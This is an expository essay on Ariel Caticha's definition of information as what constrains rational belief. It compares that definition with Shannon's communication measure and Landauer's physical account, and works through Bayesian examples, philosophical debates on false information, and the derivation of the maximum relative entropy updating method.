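# Information as what changes rational belief, compared with Shannon's measure and with physical accounts

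## Three meanings of "information" and the probability needed to compare them

The word "information" has several technical meanings. In epistemology and the theory of inference, information is whatever obliges a rational person to change their beliefs. In communication engineering, it is a quantity that depends on how many messages a source might have sent and how probable each one was. In physics, it is a feature of objects, so the state of a memory cell or a gas counts as information that the object contains. There are other meanings too. Computer scientists, for instance, sometimes measure the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it.

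Ariel Caticha, a physicist at the University at Albany, has built a theory of inference on the epistemic meaning. In *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, Caticha (2021) compares this meaning with its rivals and describes it as closer to everyday speech, where information is roughly what people want when they ask a question. The epistemic, communication and physical meanings share much of their mathematics, so they are easy to confuse, and one event usually falls under all three.

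### One test result under three descriptions

Suppose a patient tests positive for a rare disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every case (100% sensitivity) and gives a negative result to 95% of people without the disease (95% specificity), so 5% of people without the disease test positive.

Before seeing the result, with nothing else to go on, the doctor should have put the probability of disease at 0.1%. Afterwards the right figure is about 2%, as calculated below. The result is information in the epistemic sense because a rational doctor who reads and accepts it can't stay at 0.1%. Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, defines information this way, as whatever constrains rational beliefs.

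The laboratory can send the result with one binary digit if both ends have agreed that 1 means positive and 0 means negative. This is the communication meaning of information, which comes from the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes the problem as reproducing at one place a message selected at another, and calls the message's meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". On this account, it makes no difference whether the digit reports a disease or a football result. The set of messages from which the sender picks matters because the designer has to build a system that can handle any of them. In the *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* to Shannon's theory, Weaver warns that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be equal in information.

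The laboratory's computer records the result in a physical state. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, wrote in *Information Is Physical* (1991) that a 0 or a 1 might be a charge on the left electrode or the right, a spin pointing up or down, or a superconducting current flowing one way or the other. Elsewhere he called information "inevitably tied to a physical representation", and therefore subject to the laws of physics, which imply, among other things, that erasing it takes energy. Caticha suggests how physicists came to speak of objects as carrying information. They treat the states a system could be in as the possible messages, and its actual state as the message sent. Any object then carries a message about its own state, whether or not anybody reads it.

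These answers can vary separately. If the disease affected 1 person in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the laboratory would send the same digit and the computer would hold the same charge, but the doctor's probability ought to rise to 69%. If the doctor had already heard the result by telephone, the electronic report would still use a digit and set a memory cell, but the doctor's beliefs should not change. A laboratory that reported the result in a long letter would send thousands of digits to produce the same change in belief as a single digit.

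### Probability as a degree of rational belief

The 2% figure needs explaining, because this patient either has the disease or doesn't. On the frequentist interpretation, a probability is the relative frequency of an outcome in a long run of identical trials. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (Caticha, 2008) argues that this suits coins and dice but poorly suits other questions, such as the probability of life on Mars, since there is only one Mars, or the probability that some far-off digit of π is a 7. On the Bayesian interpretation, a probability is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true, and it applies readily to single cases.

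Bayesians disagree about how much freedom this leaves. Subjective Bayesians allow two reasonable people with the same evidence to hold different probabilities. Objective Bayesians treat probability as an extension of logic, so the same information should ideally lead everyone to the same probabilities. Caticha takes a position between them, arguing that turning information into probabilities always involves some judgment, but that the rules for revising those probabilities afterwards are objective.

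Why should degrees of belief obey the rules of probability at all? Caticha follows an argument from the physicist Richard Cox. Let a real number stand for the plausibility of each statement, and suppose that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once A is true. Now take three statements. "(A and B) and C" is the same claim as "A and (B and C)", so both ways of working out its plausibility must give the same number. Together with some assumptions about smoothness, that demand is enough to show that one can always rescale the numbers so that they multiply:

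P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Here P(B|A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A is true. A similar argument about a statement and its negation shows that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the resulting norm Probabilism. Under this norm, a person's degrees of belief in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities should be non-negative and sum to 1.

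Two terms describe an agent's probabilities at different times. The prior is the set of probabilities before the agent takes some new information into account, and the posterior is the set afterwards. Where the new information is an observation, Bayes' rule connects them. Since "A and B" is the same statement as "B and A", the product rule gives two expressions for one probability, P(A) × P(B|A) and P(B) × P(A|B). Setting them equal and dividing by P(B), which must not be zero, gives

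P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B)

Let A be "the patient has the disease" and B be "the test is positive". Then P(A) is 0.001 and P(B|A) is 1. P(B) is the sum of 0.001 × 1 for people with the disease and 0.999 × 0.05 for people without it, or 0.05095. The posterior, P(A|B), is 0.001/0.05095, just under 2%. Equivalently, of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and all of them test positive, but so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are well. So 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive are ill.

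The posterior can serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence. A second positive result would raise the probability from 2% to about 29% if the test's errors are independent, so that a healthy person who tested positive once is no more likely than other healthy people to test positive again.

The formula relates probabilities that the doctor holds at one time, so it does not by itself require the doctor to change any of them. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes the formula from a norm, the principle of conditionalization. Under this norm, a rational agent who becomes certain of some evidence E, and of nothing beyond it, replaces the old probability of each statement with the old probability of that statement given E. P(A|B) then becomes the agent's posterior probability for A after learning B. The norm applies only if E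 includes everything the agent has become certain of and had a probability above zero beforehand.

The expected value of a quantity is its average weighted by probability. If a quantity f takes the value f(x) when the outcome is x, its expected value is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all outcomes. For one roll of a fair die, the expected value is 3.5, even though no single roll can give that number. Expected values matter here because Shannon's entropy is an expected value, and because agents sometimes receive information in that form, as when an agent learns the average of many rolls without seeing any single roll.

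### The ideally rational agent

The doctor in these calculations is an ideally rational agent, an imaginary reasoner whose probabilities obey the rules above and who revises them as the rules require, without human limits on time, memory or skill. Caticha treats a probability as the degree to which people ought to believe a statement if they were ideally rational, and leaves aside the psychology of actual believers. The objective Bayesian version of this agent is even less like a real person, because in Caticha's description it has already thought so long and hard that only new information, and not further reflection, can change its beliefs.

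Actual people do much worse than this. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care answered the problem worked out above. The correct answer was 2%, but the median answer was 95%. That is also the specificity stated in the question, so many respondents may have mistaken the share of healthy people who test negative for the share of positive results that are correct.

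The survey also asked about a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk factors. The median estimate of her probability of breast cancer was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one; the published evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3% and 3% to 9%. Morgan and colleagues also divided each respondent's odds after a test by the odds before it, to measure how much weight the respondent gave the result. The median ratio was 9 for a positive urine culture, which matches the literature, and 21 for a positive exercise stress test, where the literature supports 2 to 2.7. So some respondents started with a poor estimate but changed it by about the right amount, while others changed theirs much too far. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, found the same tendency, with a median estimate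 of 10% for the probability of breast cancer before testing, against evidence of 0.2%.

*Medical student syndrome* (2026) treats Bayes' theorem as a normative standard and calls the failure to use the prior probability properly by its usual name, base rate neglect. The word "neglect" makes sense only against a standard. Surveys like these describe how people revise their beliefs, while the epistemic meaning of information concerns how they should. The surveys don't settle that question, just as schoolchildren's mistakes in long division don't change the rules of arithmetic. If a doctor reads the positive result and jumps to 95%, the result is still information, but the doctor should have moved to 2%.

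### Surprisal, Shannon entropy and relative entropy

A biased coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 is enough to illustrate the remaining quantities. All the logarithms are to base 2.

The surprisal of an outcome x with probability p(x) is

log(1/p(x))

For this coin, heads has a surprisal of log(4/3), about 0.415 bits, and tails has a surprisal of log 4, or 2 bits. Rarer outcomes have larger surprisals, and an outcome that is certain has a surprisal of zero. The probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, so the logarithm makes their surprisals add. Two tails in a row, for example, have a surprisal of 4 bits.

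Shannon entropy is the expected value of the surprisal:

H(p) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x))

The coin's entropy is 3/4 × 0.415 + 1/4 × 2, or about 0.811 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a coin, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Entropy describes the whole distribution, so this coin's entropy is 0.811 bits whichever way it lands, while the surprisal is either 0.415 or 2 bits, depending on the outcome.

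Relative entropy compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Suppose an agent first believes that the coin is fair, so the prior q is (1/2, 1/2), and then learns of the bias and moves to the posterior p, (3/4, 1/4). The relative entropy of posterior to prior, D(p‖q), is 3/4 × log(3/2) + 1/4 × log(1/2), or about 0.189 bits. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Reversing the order gives D(q‖p), which is about 0.208 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Relative entropy is infinite if the posterior gives some probability to an outcome that had zero probability under the prior.

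The bit is the unit of information when the logarithm has base 2. Shannon, who credits the word to J. W. Tukey, explains the choice of a logarithm with relays, which are switches with two stable positions. Each additional relay doubles the number of possible states, so N relays have 2 to the power N states, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is N. With a logarithmic measure, two punched cards also hold twice as much information as one, which seems natural. Other bases only change the unit. Natural logarithms give natural units, or nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Base 10 gives decimal digits, each equal to about 3.32 bits.

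"Bit" also means a binary digit, a 0 or a 1. A binary digit has an entropy of one bit only when 0 and 1 are equally probable. The laboratory's report occupies one binary digit, but only about 5.1% of tests come back positive. A positive result therefore has a surprisal of about 4.3 bits, a negative result has a surprisal of less than 0.1 bits, and the entropy of the report is about 0.29 bits.

Finally, there is a difference of sign. The quantity that Caticha writes as S[p,q] is relative entropy with a minus in front:

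S[p,q] = −Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) = −D(p‖q)

For the coin, S is −0.189 bits. S is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero when the posterior and prior coincide. Maximizing entropy, as Caticha prescribes, therefore selects the same distribution as minimizing relative entropy. Caticha calls S simply "entropy", on the ground that every entropy is relative to some prior, even if only an unstated uniform one. When q is uniform over n outcomes, S[p,q] equals H(p) − log n, which for the coin is 0.811 − 1 = −0.189. With a uniform prior, the same distribution therefore maximizes both S and Shannon entropy, but with any other prior the maximizing distributions can differ.

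## Deciding whether something counts as information

Before calculating a posterior, an agent has to decide whether a message is information. For Caticha, a message is information if it limits what the agent can rationally continue to believe. But Caticha has worded this definition in several ways over the years, and some messages count as information under one version but not another.

### Constraint and change

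In 2007 Caticha defined information as "whatever constrains rational beliefs" and, a few lines later, as whatever forces those beliefs to change. *Entropic Inference* (2010) began with the change and offered the constraint as a more explicit version of the same idea. *Entropic Inference and the Foundations of Physics* (2012) separated the two. It defined information in general as whatever affects and so constrains rational beliefs, and new information as what forces them to change, which consists of a set of constraints on the posteriors that the agent may adopt. *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* (2014) again defined information by its relation to the beliefs of ideally rational agents. In 2021 Caticha defined it as "that which induces a change from one state of rational belief to another", and added that the constraints are the information. Caticha had used nearly the same words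 in the 2008 lectures, so it is mostly the emphasis that has changed.

A constraint here is a condition on probabilities. A doctor who accepts that a test came back positive can keep only the distributions that give a positive result a probability of 1. A gambler who accepts that the expected value of a loaded die is 4 can keep only the distributions with that expected value. Many distributions satisfy the constraint in each case, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing among them, but not a number for how much information there was.

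Caticha compares information to force in Newton's mechanics. Information changes the probabilities that describe a state of belief, much as a force changes the momentum that describes a body's state of motion. The counterpart of inertia is the principle of minimal updating, under which beliefs change only as far as new information requires. Without new information they do not change, just as a body's momentum stays constant when no force acts on it.

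The analogy is limited because a push moves a billiard ball automatically, whereas an agent has to judge a message before it counts as information. A real person may also accept the message and still fail to revise their beliefs. Caticha calls the revision "a moral imperative" once the agent has identified something as information.

Other writers had already defined information, or something close to it, by its effect on the receiver. In 1969 the physicist Donald MacKay called it "a distinction that makes a difference", a phrase the philosopher Luciano Floridi quotes in *From Data to Semantic Information* (2003). The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *The Image* (1956), took the meaning of a message to be the change it produces in the receiver's picture of the world. The information scientist Bertram Brookes wrote the idea as an equation, K[S] + ΔI = K[S + ΔS], in which the information ΔI turns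 one structure of knowledge into another.

Caticha adds a norm and a method of calculation to this tradition. A baseless rumour that panics a crowd makes a difference to the crowd, but under Caticha's norm it is information only if a rational member of the crowd would have had to believe it. Brookes's equation is written as a sum but gives no way to calculate the right-hand side from the left. In Caticha's method, a prior and a constraint, together with the principle of minimal updating, normally yield a definite posterior.

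### From a message to a constraint

According to the 2012 book, an agent can ignore a message that agrees with what it already believes. If the message disagrees, the agent has to decide whether the source is reliable. If it is, the agent must revise its beliefs; otherwise, the message is no different from noise.

"Agrees" needs a strict reading. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely might say that a forecast of certain rain agrees with them, yet accepting the forecast would raise their probability to 100%. It is safer to work out which probability distributions the message would rule out, then check whether the agent's current distribution is one of them. If it is, the agent has to decide whether to trust the source.

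A written report of a test result gives no new information to a doctor who has already accepted the result by telephone, because it rules out nothing the doctor still considers possible. If the doctor only half trusted the caller, the report would still give some information.

Suppose that a technician loses the sample and invents a positive result. The doctor has no reason for suspicion and raises the probability from 0.1% to 2%, as any rational doctor would, so the invented result is information for this doctor. Caticha accepts this consequence: "False information is information too", at least as long as the agent is prepared to accept it.

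A true report can fail to be information. Suppose the test was done properly, but the doctor has heard that the laboratory mixed up hundreds of labels that week and concludes that the name on the report is no guide to whose blood was tested. The doctor then rightly leaves the probability at 0.1%.

The case is less clear if the doctor distrusts the report for a bad reason, such as disliking the technician. Caticha writes that a message becomes information when, after evaluating it, "we feel compelled to revise our beliefs". Taken literally, that would let people avoid information by being stubborn. But the definition refers to rational beliefs, and an ideally rational agent with the doctor's background knowledge would have accepted the report. On this reading, the report is information that the doctor has failed to use. This reading seems better, because without the norm of rationality Caticha's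 account would reduce to Boulding's.

Caticha's treatment of prejudice has the same weakness. Caticha says that prejudices, superstitions and divine revelations perhaps fall outside the subject, but should count as information insofar as they affect beliefs just as other information does. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement, in both the 2010 and the 2021 papers, that a rational agent exercise judgment before accepting a constraint. Suppose that a doctor feels, on no evidence, that people from a certain town are sickly, and starts from a 1% probability of disease instead of 0.1%. After a positive test, Bayes' rule gives 17%. The calculation would be the same if the 1% came from a sound survey of the town. But nothing obliged the doctor to adopt the 1%, so it is more accurate to say that a prejudice affects beliefs as information does but is not information. A child who learns a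 falsehood from parents who are usually right, by contrast, has a reason to accept it. Caticha does firmly exclude limited computing power from information, even though it influences people's inferences.

An extreme prejudice also prevents later evidence from changing a belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor, so a prior of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. In Caticha's example, a person who is certain that Jupiter has no moons may not bother to look through the telescope, and if they do see little bright spots, they will probably dismiss them as an optical illusion.

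Most sources deserve partial trust. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* models a source with two probabilities: p, that the source reports a statement when it is true, and q, that it reports the statement when it is false. A perfect truth-teller has p = 1 and q = 0. If p and q are equal, the source is a randomizer. If the statement has a prior probability of 10%, a report from the truth-teller raises it to 100%, a report from the randomizer leaves it at 10%, and a report from a source with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 raises it to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

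In this model the agent accepts only that the source made the report, and the source's reliability determines how much the report should change the agent's belief. If the source turns out to be corrupt, the agent can lower the estimate of p or raise that of q. If the agent had instead given the statement itself a probability of 1, Bayes' rule could never lower it. The agent still has to judge the source's reliability to set p and q, and Caticha concedes that such judgments are the results of earlier inferences and are themselves fallible.

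### Constraints that leave beliefs as they were

Suppose an agent thinks that a die is fair, and then learns from a reliable source that its expected value is 3.5. The message constrains the agent's beliefs by ruling out many distributions, but it doesn't change them, because a fair die already has that expected value. The message therefore counts as information on the 2007 wording but not on the 2021 wording.

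The 2012 distinction between information and new information deals with most of this. The statement about the die is information because it constrains belief, but it is not new information for this agent, whose prior already satisfies it. This reading doesn't fully match the 2012 account, because Caticha also defines new information as a set of constraints without requiring that the prior violate them. Adding that requirement would be a small change. Similarly, in mechanics, a wire constrains a bead that slides along it but pushes the bead only if the bead would otherwise leave the wire.

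The agent should still keep the satisfied constraint, however. Suppose the agent next learns that the probability of a six is 1/2. Without the earlier message, minimal updating would divide the other half equally among the remaining faces, 1/10 each, for an expected value of 4.5. If the expected value must also be 3.5, the six contributes 3, so the other faces must contribute 0.5 in total. Since they share a probability of 1/2, all of it must go to the one. The agent must now be certain that the die shows a one or a six. So a message that changed none of the agent's probabilities when it arrived can greatly affect what the agent should believe later. Similarly, a long run of coin tosses can leave the predicted chance of heads at 1/2 while making that prediction harder for later tosses to change.

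Priors and likelihoods raise a related problem. Caticha counts three pieces of information in an ordinary Bayesian calculation: the prior, the data, and the likelihood, which relates the data to what the agent wants to know about. For the doctor, these are the rarity of the disease, the positive result, and the test's error rates. Only the positive result seems to change anything, since the other two were already there.

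But the test's specificity and the disease's frequency can be news to the doctor. If the doctor learns after the test that its specificity is 99.9% and not 95%, the probability of disease should rise from 2% to 50%, with no new data about the patient. A correction to the disease's frequency would also force a revision. Once learned, these facts constrain what the doctor can conclude from the next result, so they are information in the general 2012 sense. The first prior is a harder case because it replaced no earlier belief. Caticha grants that some subjectivity is unavoidable there, and relies on later data to outweigh it. Such a prior constrains later posteriors, but it is a stretch to say that it informed anybody.

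### Old evidence

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the excess, and physicists have regarded it ever since as strong evidence for the theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble saying so. By 1915 the excess was common knowledge, so its probability was 1. Anything with a probability of 1 also has a probability of 1 given any hypothesis H that the agent thinks possible, and Bayes' rule becomes

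P(H|E) = P(H) × 1/1 = P(H)

If evidence E is already certain, learning it does not change the probability of a theory H. Even if P(E) is 0.99, learning E can multiply the probability of H by at most 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%. The same problem applies to Caticha's 2012 book, where evidence confirms a hypothesis by making it more probable.

The best reply is that being information differs from being evidence. A week after the test, the doctor is certain that the result was positive, so hearing it again would change nothing. The result is still the reason the doctor's probability is 2% rather than 0.1%. The doctor can measure the result's support by comparing the probabilities before and after the test, which show that the result multiplied the probability by nearly 20.

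This works less well for Einstein, because nobody in 1858 had any probability for general relativity. We would have to imagine a physicist who knew everything physicists knew in 1915 except how Mercury behaved, and it isn't obvious how many related facts that physicist would also have to forget, such as the failed search for an extra planet near the Sun. Some philosophers say instead that physicists learned in 1915, by reasoning, that the theory implied Mercury's excess precession. Either way, the definition of information still holds, but it can't also serve as a definition of evidence.

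### Whether the definition is circular

Defining information as what changes rational beliefs is circular if a rational agent is defined as one that changes its beliefs when, and only when, it receives information. The 2014 paper's phrase "rational beliefs are constrained beliefs" is open to this objection if it is all one knows about rationality.

Caticha's account of rationality goes beyond consistency requirements of Cox's kind, which govern an agent's probabilities at any one time. Caticha also wants a method for revising those probabilities that applies to every subject matter, changes beliefs as little as possible, and respects independence. If an agent believes that two systems are independent and learns something about one, it shouldn't matter whether the analysis includes the other. The principle of minimal updating mentions "new information", but one can replace those words with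 "constraint", meaning a set of permitted distributions. Such a set can be defined without reference to rationality, so the calculation isn't circular.

Caticha says that agents must use judgment before accepting a constraint and notes that this raises questions about which judgments are sound, but he doesn't answer them. He likens the choice of constraints in a problem to the choice of forces in mechanics. "A force is whatever changes motion" would be nearly empty on its own, but physicists also have laws for particular forces, such as gravity, which predict the force before anybody sees the motion. There is no general law that gives the constraint corresponding to a newspaper story or a friend's remark, although models with hit rates and false-alarm rates supply one for simple reports if the agent knows the rates. The definition of information is therefore incomplete more than circular,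 because it lacks a general way to get from a report to a constraint, which is what people argue about most in practice.

### Whether information has to be true

Many philosophers would refuse to call the technician's invented result information. Fred Dretske argued in 1981 that information is what can yield knowledge, and that since knowledge requires truth, information does too. On this view, false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) points out that Dretske was describing what he called the "nuclear sense" of the word and readily accepted that it had others.

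In *From Data to Semantic Information*, Floridi defines information as data that are well-formed, meaningful and truthful. One of Floridi's arguments for requiring truth uses a grammatical test, which asks whether a description can be split in two. A male constable is male and is a constable, but a false constable is not a constable. Floridi holds that "false information" resembles "false constable", because "the earth has two moons" isn't both false and information about the earth's moons. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that it is both, and that anyone who denies this has assumed what the argument was supposed to prove. They seem to be right, because the test sorts the phrases correctly only for someone who already knows which nouns require truth.

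Floridi also argues that if falsehoods count as information, changing the meaning of a text can never destroy information. On that view, someone could insert "not" into every true sentence of a chemistry manuscript and it would be as informative as before. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that the total amount of information might stay the same, but readers usually care about whether the original information is still there and how good the information is. The altered manuscript has lost the original information, and what replaced it is worse.

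A more technical argument starts from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap's 1952 theory, the first detailed account of the information in sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, they measured a sentence's information by its surprisal, based on its probability of being true before any evidence. A contradiction has a probability of 0, so it gets infinite information. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result, remarking that a contradiction "is too informative to be true". Floridi's requirement that information be true removes the problem.

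Caticha's definition excludes contradictions and tautologies without requiring information to be true. Under it, a message is information only if an agent can accept it, and an agent can't accept a contradiction because no probability distribution satisfies one. Every distribution satisfies a tautology, so a tautology changes nothing. *Does semantic information need to be truthful?* also defends a truth-neutral definition, but does so by separating being information from being informative and making only the second depend on truth. Even being informative may not depend on truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a caterer for an event that 200 people will attend. The false statement "there will be 201 people" is more informative, on any natural understanding of the word, than the true statement that there will be between 100 and 200.

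James Fetzer argued in 2004 that information can be false, citing sentences such as "There is life elsewhere in the universe", whose truth may never be known. Scarantino and Piccinini agree that information can be false but reject his argument, because a sentence might have to be true to count as information even if we can't know whether it is true. They argue instead from how scientists use the word. Psychologists study how people process false information, and computer scientists say a machine processes information whether or not its data are accurate.

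They also argue that signals which only make something more probable carry information about it. A doorbell carries information about a visitor if a visitor is more likely when it rings than when it doesn't, even when children have rung it and run away. This is close to Caticha's view, and it helps to separate misleading results from invented ones. In the doctor's example, about 98% of the patients who test positive are well. Their results are misleading, but they did test positive, and a rational doctor who moves to a 2% probability of illness has made no mistake. The technician's invention is different because the reported result never happened.

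Much of this disagreement may be only about the word "information". Floridi's paper expressly sets aside the senses of the word connected with subjective uncertainty and probability, which include Caticha's. In a reply to Scarantino and Piccinini, quoted in the blog post *False Information*, Floridi compared their approach to a supermarket's, which puts tomatoes next to the salad although a botanist would call them fruit. *A Floridian Dilemma* concludes that the dispute between Floridi and critics such as Don Fallis is verbal, and recommends defining information without reference to truth.

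There is good reason to follow that recommendation in a theory of how to revise beliefs. To update on all and only the true messages, an agent would need to know which messages were true before reading them, and would then have little left to learn. A rule that people can follow has to start from what they have reason to accept. A theory of knowledge, however, has to require truth, because nobody can know something false, however good their reasons.

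Suppose the technician confesses. The doctor's probability should then drop from 2% back to 0.1%. Caticha would say that the doctor received information twice, while Floridi would say that the doctor was misinformed once and then informed once. They would agree about what the doctor should have believed at every stage.

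## Calculating the new beliefs

Accepting a message as information gives an agent a constraint, but more than one distribution usually satisfies it. Suppose a gambler thinks that a die is fair and then accepts that the expected value of a roll is 4.5, not 3.5. The gambler could now give a probability of 1/2 each to the four and the five; 1/4 each to the three, four, five and six; or 1/2 to the six and 1/10 to every other face. Infinitely many other distributions would also work.

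The same gap exists with a medical test, although it is easier to miss. A doctor who accepts a positive result must give a probability of 1 to "the test was positive", but this doesn't settle the probability of disease. The doctor could raise that probability from 0.1% to 2%, raise it to 95% or leave it unchanged. Each choice would satisfy the constraint, and the new probabilities would obey the sum and product rules. So agreement with the new information is necessary, as Caticha says, but it isn't enough to determine the new probabilities.

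The principle of minimal updating is that an agent should discard only the beliefs that new information has made obsolete, because what people learned in the past is valuable. The gambler who assigns all the probability to the four and the five violates this principle by ruling out a six for no reason. A doctor who learns that the test was positive has learned nothing about how often people with positive results are ill, so that conditional probability should stay the same.

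To make "minimal" precise, Caticha starts by listing features of the prior that the agent should leave unchanged, rather than by choosing one of the many measures of how far beliefs have moved. He argues that rules of this kind give people less room to disagree, because a belief can change in countless ways but can stay the same in only one.

### From Jaynes to Caticha

An old rule, usually credited to Laplace, gives equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any. It works for a fair die but can't make use of an expected value. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more general rule, now called MaxEnt, which is to choose the distribution with the most Shannon entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. Shannon had argued that his entropy was the only formula that could measure the information missing from a distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of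 Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* describes MaxEnt informally as choosing the least committal distribution, which is roughly the flattest. Jaynes showed that the usual formulas of statistical mechanics follow from the rule.

But Jaynes designed MaxEnt to assign probabilities, not to revise them, so it does not allow for an arbitrary prior. It also depends on Shannon's conditions for a measure of information. One of these conditions specifies how uncertainty adds up when outcomes are grouped. Caticha finds it reasonable but doubts that it is necessary.

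In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson set conditions on the method of updating beliefs instead of on a measure of information. Their main condition was consistency, meaning that if an agent can solve a problem in two ways, the answers must agree. With this approach, one can use entropy without first deciding what it measures.

In 1988 John Skilling added the idea of ranking the candidate distributions and picking the highest. He also added a method for finding the right ranking, which philosophers call eliminative induction. Its premise, in Caticha's words, is "If a general theory exists, it must apply to special cases." One collects cases in which the right answer is clear and discards every theory that gets any of them wrong, in the hope that exactly one survives. Skilling was trying to reconstruct the intensities in images. Caticha thinks this was an unfortunate choice of problem, because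 the poor results led many people to lose confidence in entropy methods generally.

Caticha applied Skilling's approach to Shore and Johnson's problem. Caticha and Giffin showed in *Updating Probabilities* (2006) that the resulting method includes Bayes' rule. This joined the Bayesian and MaxEnt traditions, which had seemed separate because Bayes' rule can't handle every kind of constraint, though it accepts any prior, and MaxEnt accepts any constraint but not every prior. P. M. Williams had already derived Bayes' rule from relative entropy in 1980, but Caticha thinks the result never got the attention it deserved.

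### How two criteria leave one formula

The derivation starts by ranking the candidate distributions. An agent who prefers one distribution to a second, and the second to a third, should prefer the first to the third. Assigning each candidate a real number and choosing the highest guarantees this. Caticha calls the number entropy and writes it S[p,q], because the merit of a candidate p must depend on the prior q that the agent is revising. S could still be almost any formula, but two criteria, here called locality and independence, eliminate all but one.

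Locality requires that information about one set of outcomes not change the probabilities conditional on any set that doesn't overlap it. Suppose an agent thinks a die is fair, and then learns only that a six has a probability of 1/2. The agent has learned nothing about which face comes up when it isn't a six, so each of the other five faces keeps its conditional probability of 1/5, and the agent should now give each a probability of 1/10.

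To see what this implies for S, consider how fast S changes as the probability of one outcome rises slightly. Call this rate the outcome's slope. At the highest-ranked distribution that the constraints allow, the slopes have to balance, or the agent could improve the ranking by shifting a little probability from one outcome to another. If the slope for the two depended on the probability of the six, news about the six would upset the balance between the two and the three, and their conditional probabilities would change. Locality forbids this however one divides up the outcomes. The slope for each outcome can therefore depend only on that outcome's own prior and posterior probabilities. The function must also be the same for every outcome, because the labels carry no information. S is therefore a sum over cases,

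S[p,q] = Σ F(p(x), q(x))

where F is still unknown.

Independence requires that if two systems are independent under the prior, and the new information doesn't link them, they should remain independent under the posterior. Take a die with prior q₁ and a coin with prior q₂, so that the joint prior is q₁q₂. If the agent learns new probabilities P₁ for the die and nothing about the coin, the joint posterior should be P₁q₂. For this to be the highest-ranked candidate, the slope at P₁q₂ must be the same whichever way the coin lands, for every possible q₂. That can only happen if q₂ cancels, so the slope depends only on the ratio of posterior to prior, p/q.

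Now suppose the agent learns new probabilities for the coin as well. The joint posterior should be P₁P₂, and its ratio to the prior is the die's ratio times the coin's ratio. For this candidate to rank highest, the slope has to split into one part that depends on the die plus another that depends on the coin. The slope must therefore turn a product into a sum, and the smooth functions that do this are logarithms, give or take constants:

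slope = a log(p/q) + b

Working back from the slope to F gives a × p log(p/q), together with a multiple of p and a constant. Neither of the extra terms affects the ranking: the constant is the same for every candidate, and so is the sum of the multiples of p, because probabilities add up to 1. The size of a only sets the scale, and its sign determines whether the best candidate has the highest number or the lowest. Setting a to −1 gives

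S[p,q] = −Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

which is relative entropy with a minus sign. The ME method is therefore to choose, among the distributions that satisfy the constraints, the one with the smallest relative entropy to the prior. For a continuous quantity the sum becomes an integral, and the ranking doesn't depend on the coordinates in which one expresses the quantity.

An example shows what can go wrong when an updating rule violates the independence criterion. Suppose an agent believes that two coins are fair and independent, and then learns that each lands heads with probability 3/4. The ME method multiplies the probabilities, giving 9/16 for two heads, 3/16 for each mixed result and 1/16 for two tails. Another rule might choose the distribution that minimizes the sum of p²/q. This rule satisfies locality and leaves the prior unchanged when there is no new information, but here it gives 1/2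 for two heads, 1/4 for each mixed result and 0 for two tails. An agent who followed it would become certain that the coins never both land tails, despite having learned nothing about a connection between them.

The coins might be connected. Caticha accepts that induction is risky, and claims only that independence should be the default when the prior includes it and the new evidence contains nothing about it. This default is a design choice. He stresses that it "is not a consistency requirement", because the systems' independence isn't part of the new information. He defends the choice on the grounds that science would be impossible if nobody could study one part of the world while neglecting the rest.

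### The recipe, and a loaded die

Suppose the new information fixes the expected value of some quantity f(x) at F. The agent needs the distribution that maximizes S among those that sum to 1 and give f the right expected value. The standard tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers. At the maximum, no small shift of probability that respects both conditions can raise S. This is true only if the slope of S at each outcome equals a constant plus some multiple of f(x). Since that slope is −log(p/q) plus a constant, log(p/q) must also be a constant plus a multiple of f(x). Taking exponentials gives

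p(x) = q(x) e^(λf(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(x) e^(λf(x))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier λ makes the expected value equal F, so it is the solution of d(log Z)/dλ = F. A computer usually has to find it by trial and error. If the agent knows several expected values, each adds a term to the exponent, which is its own multiplier times its quantity.

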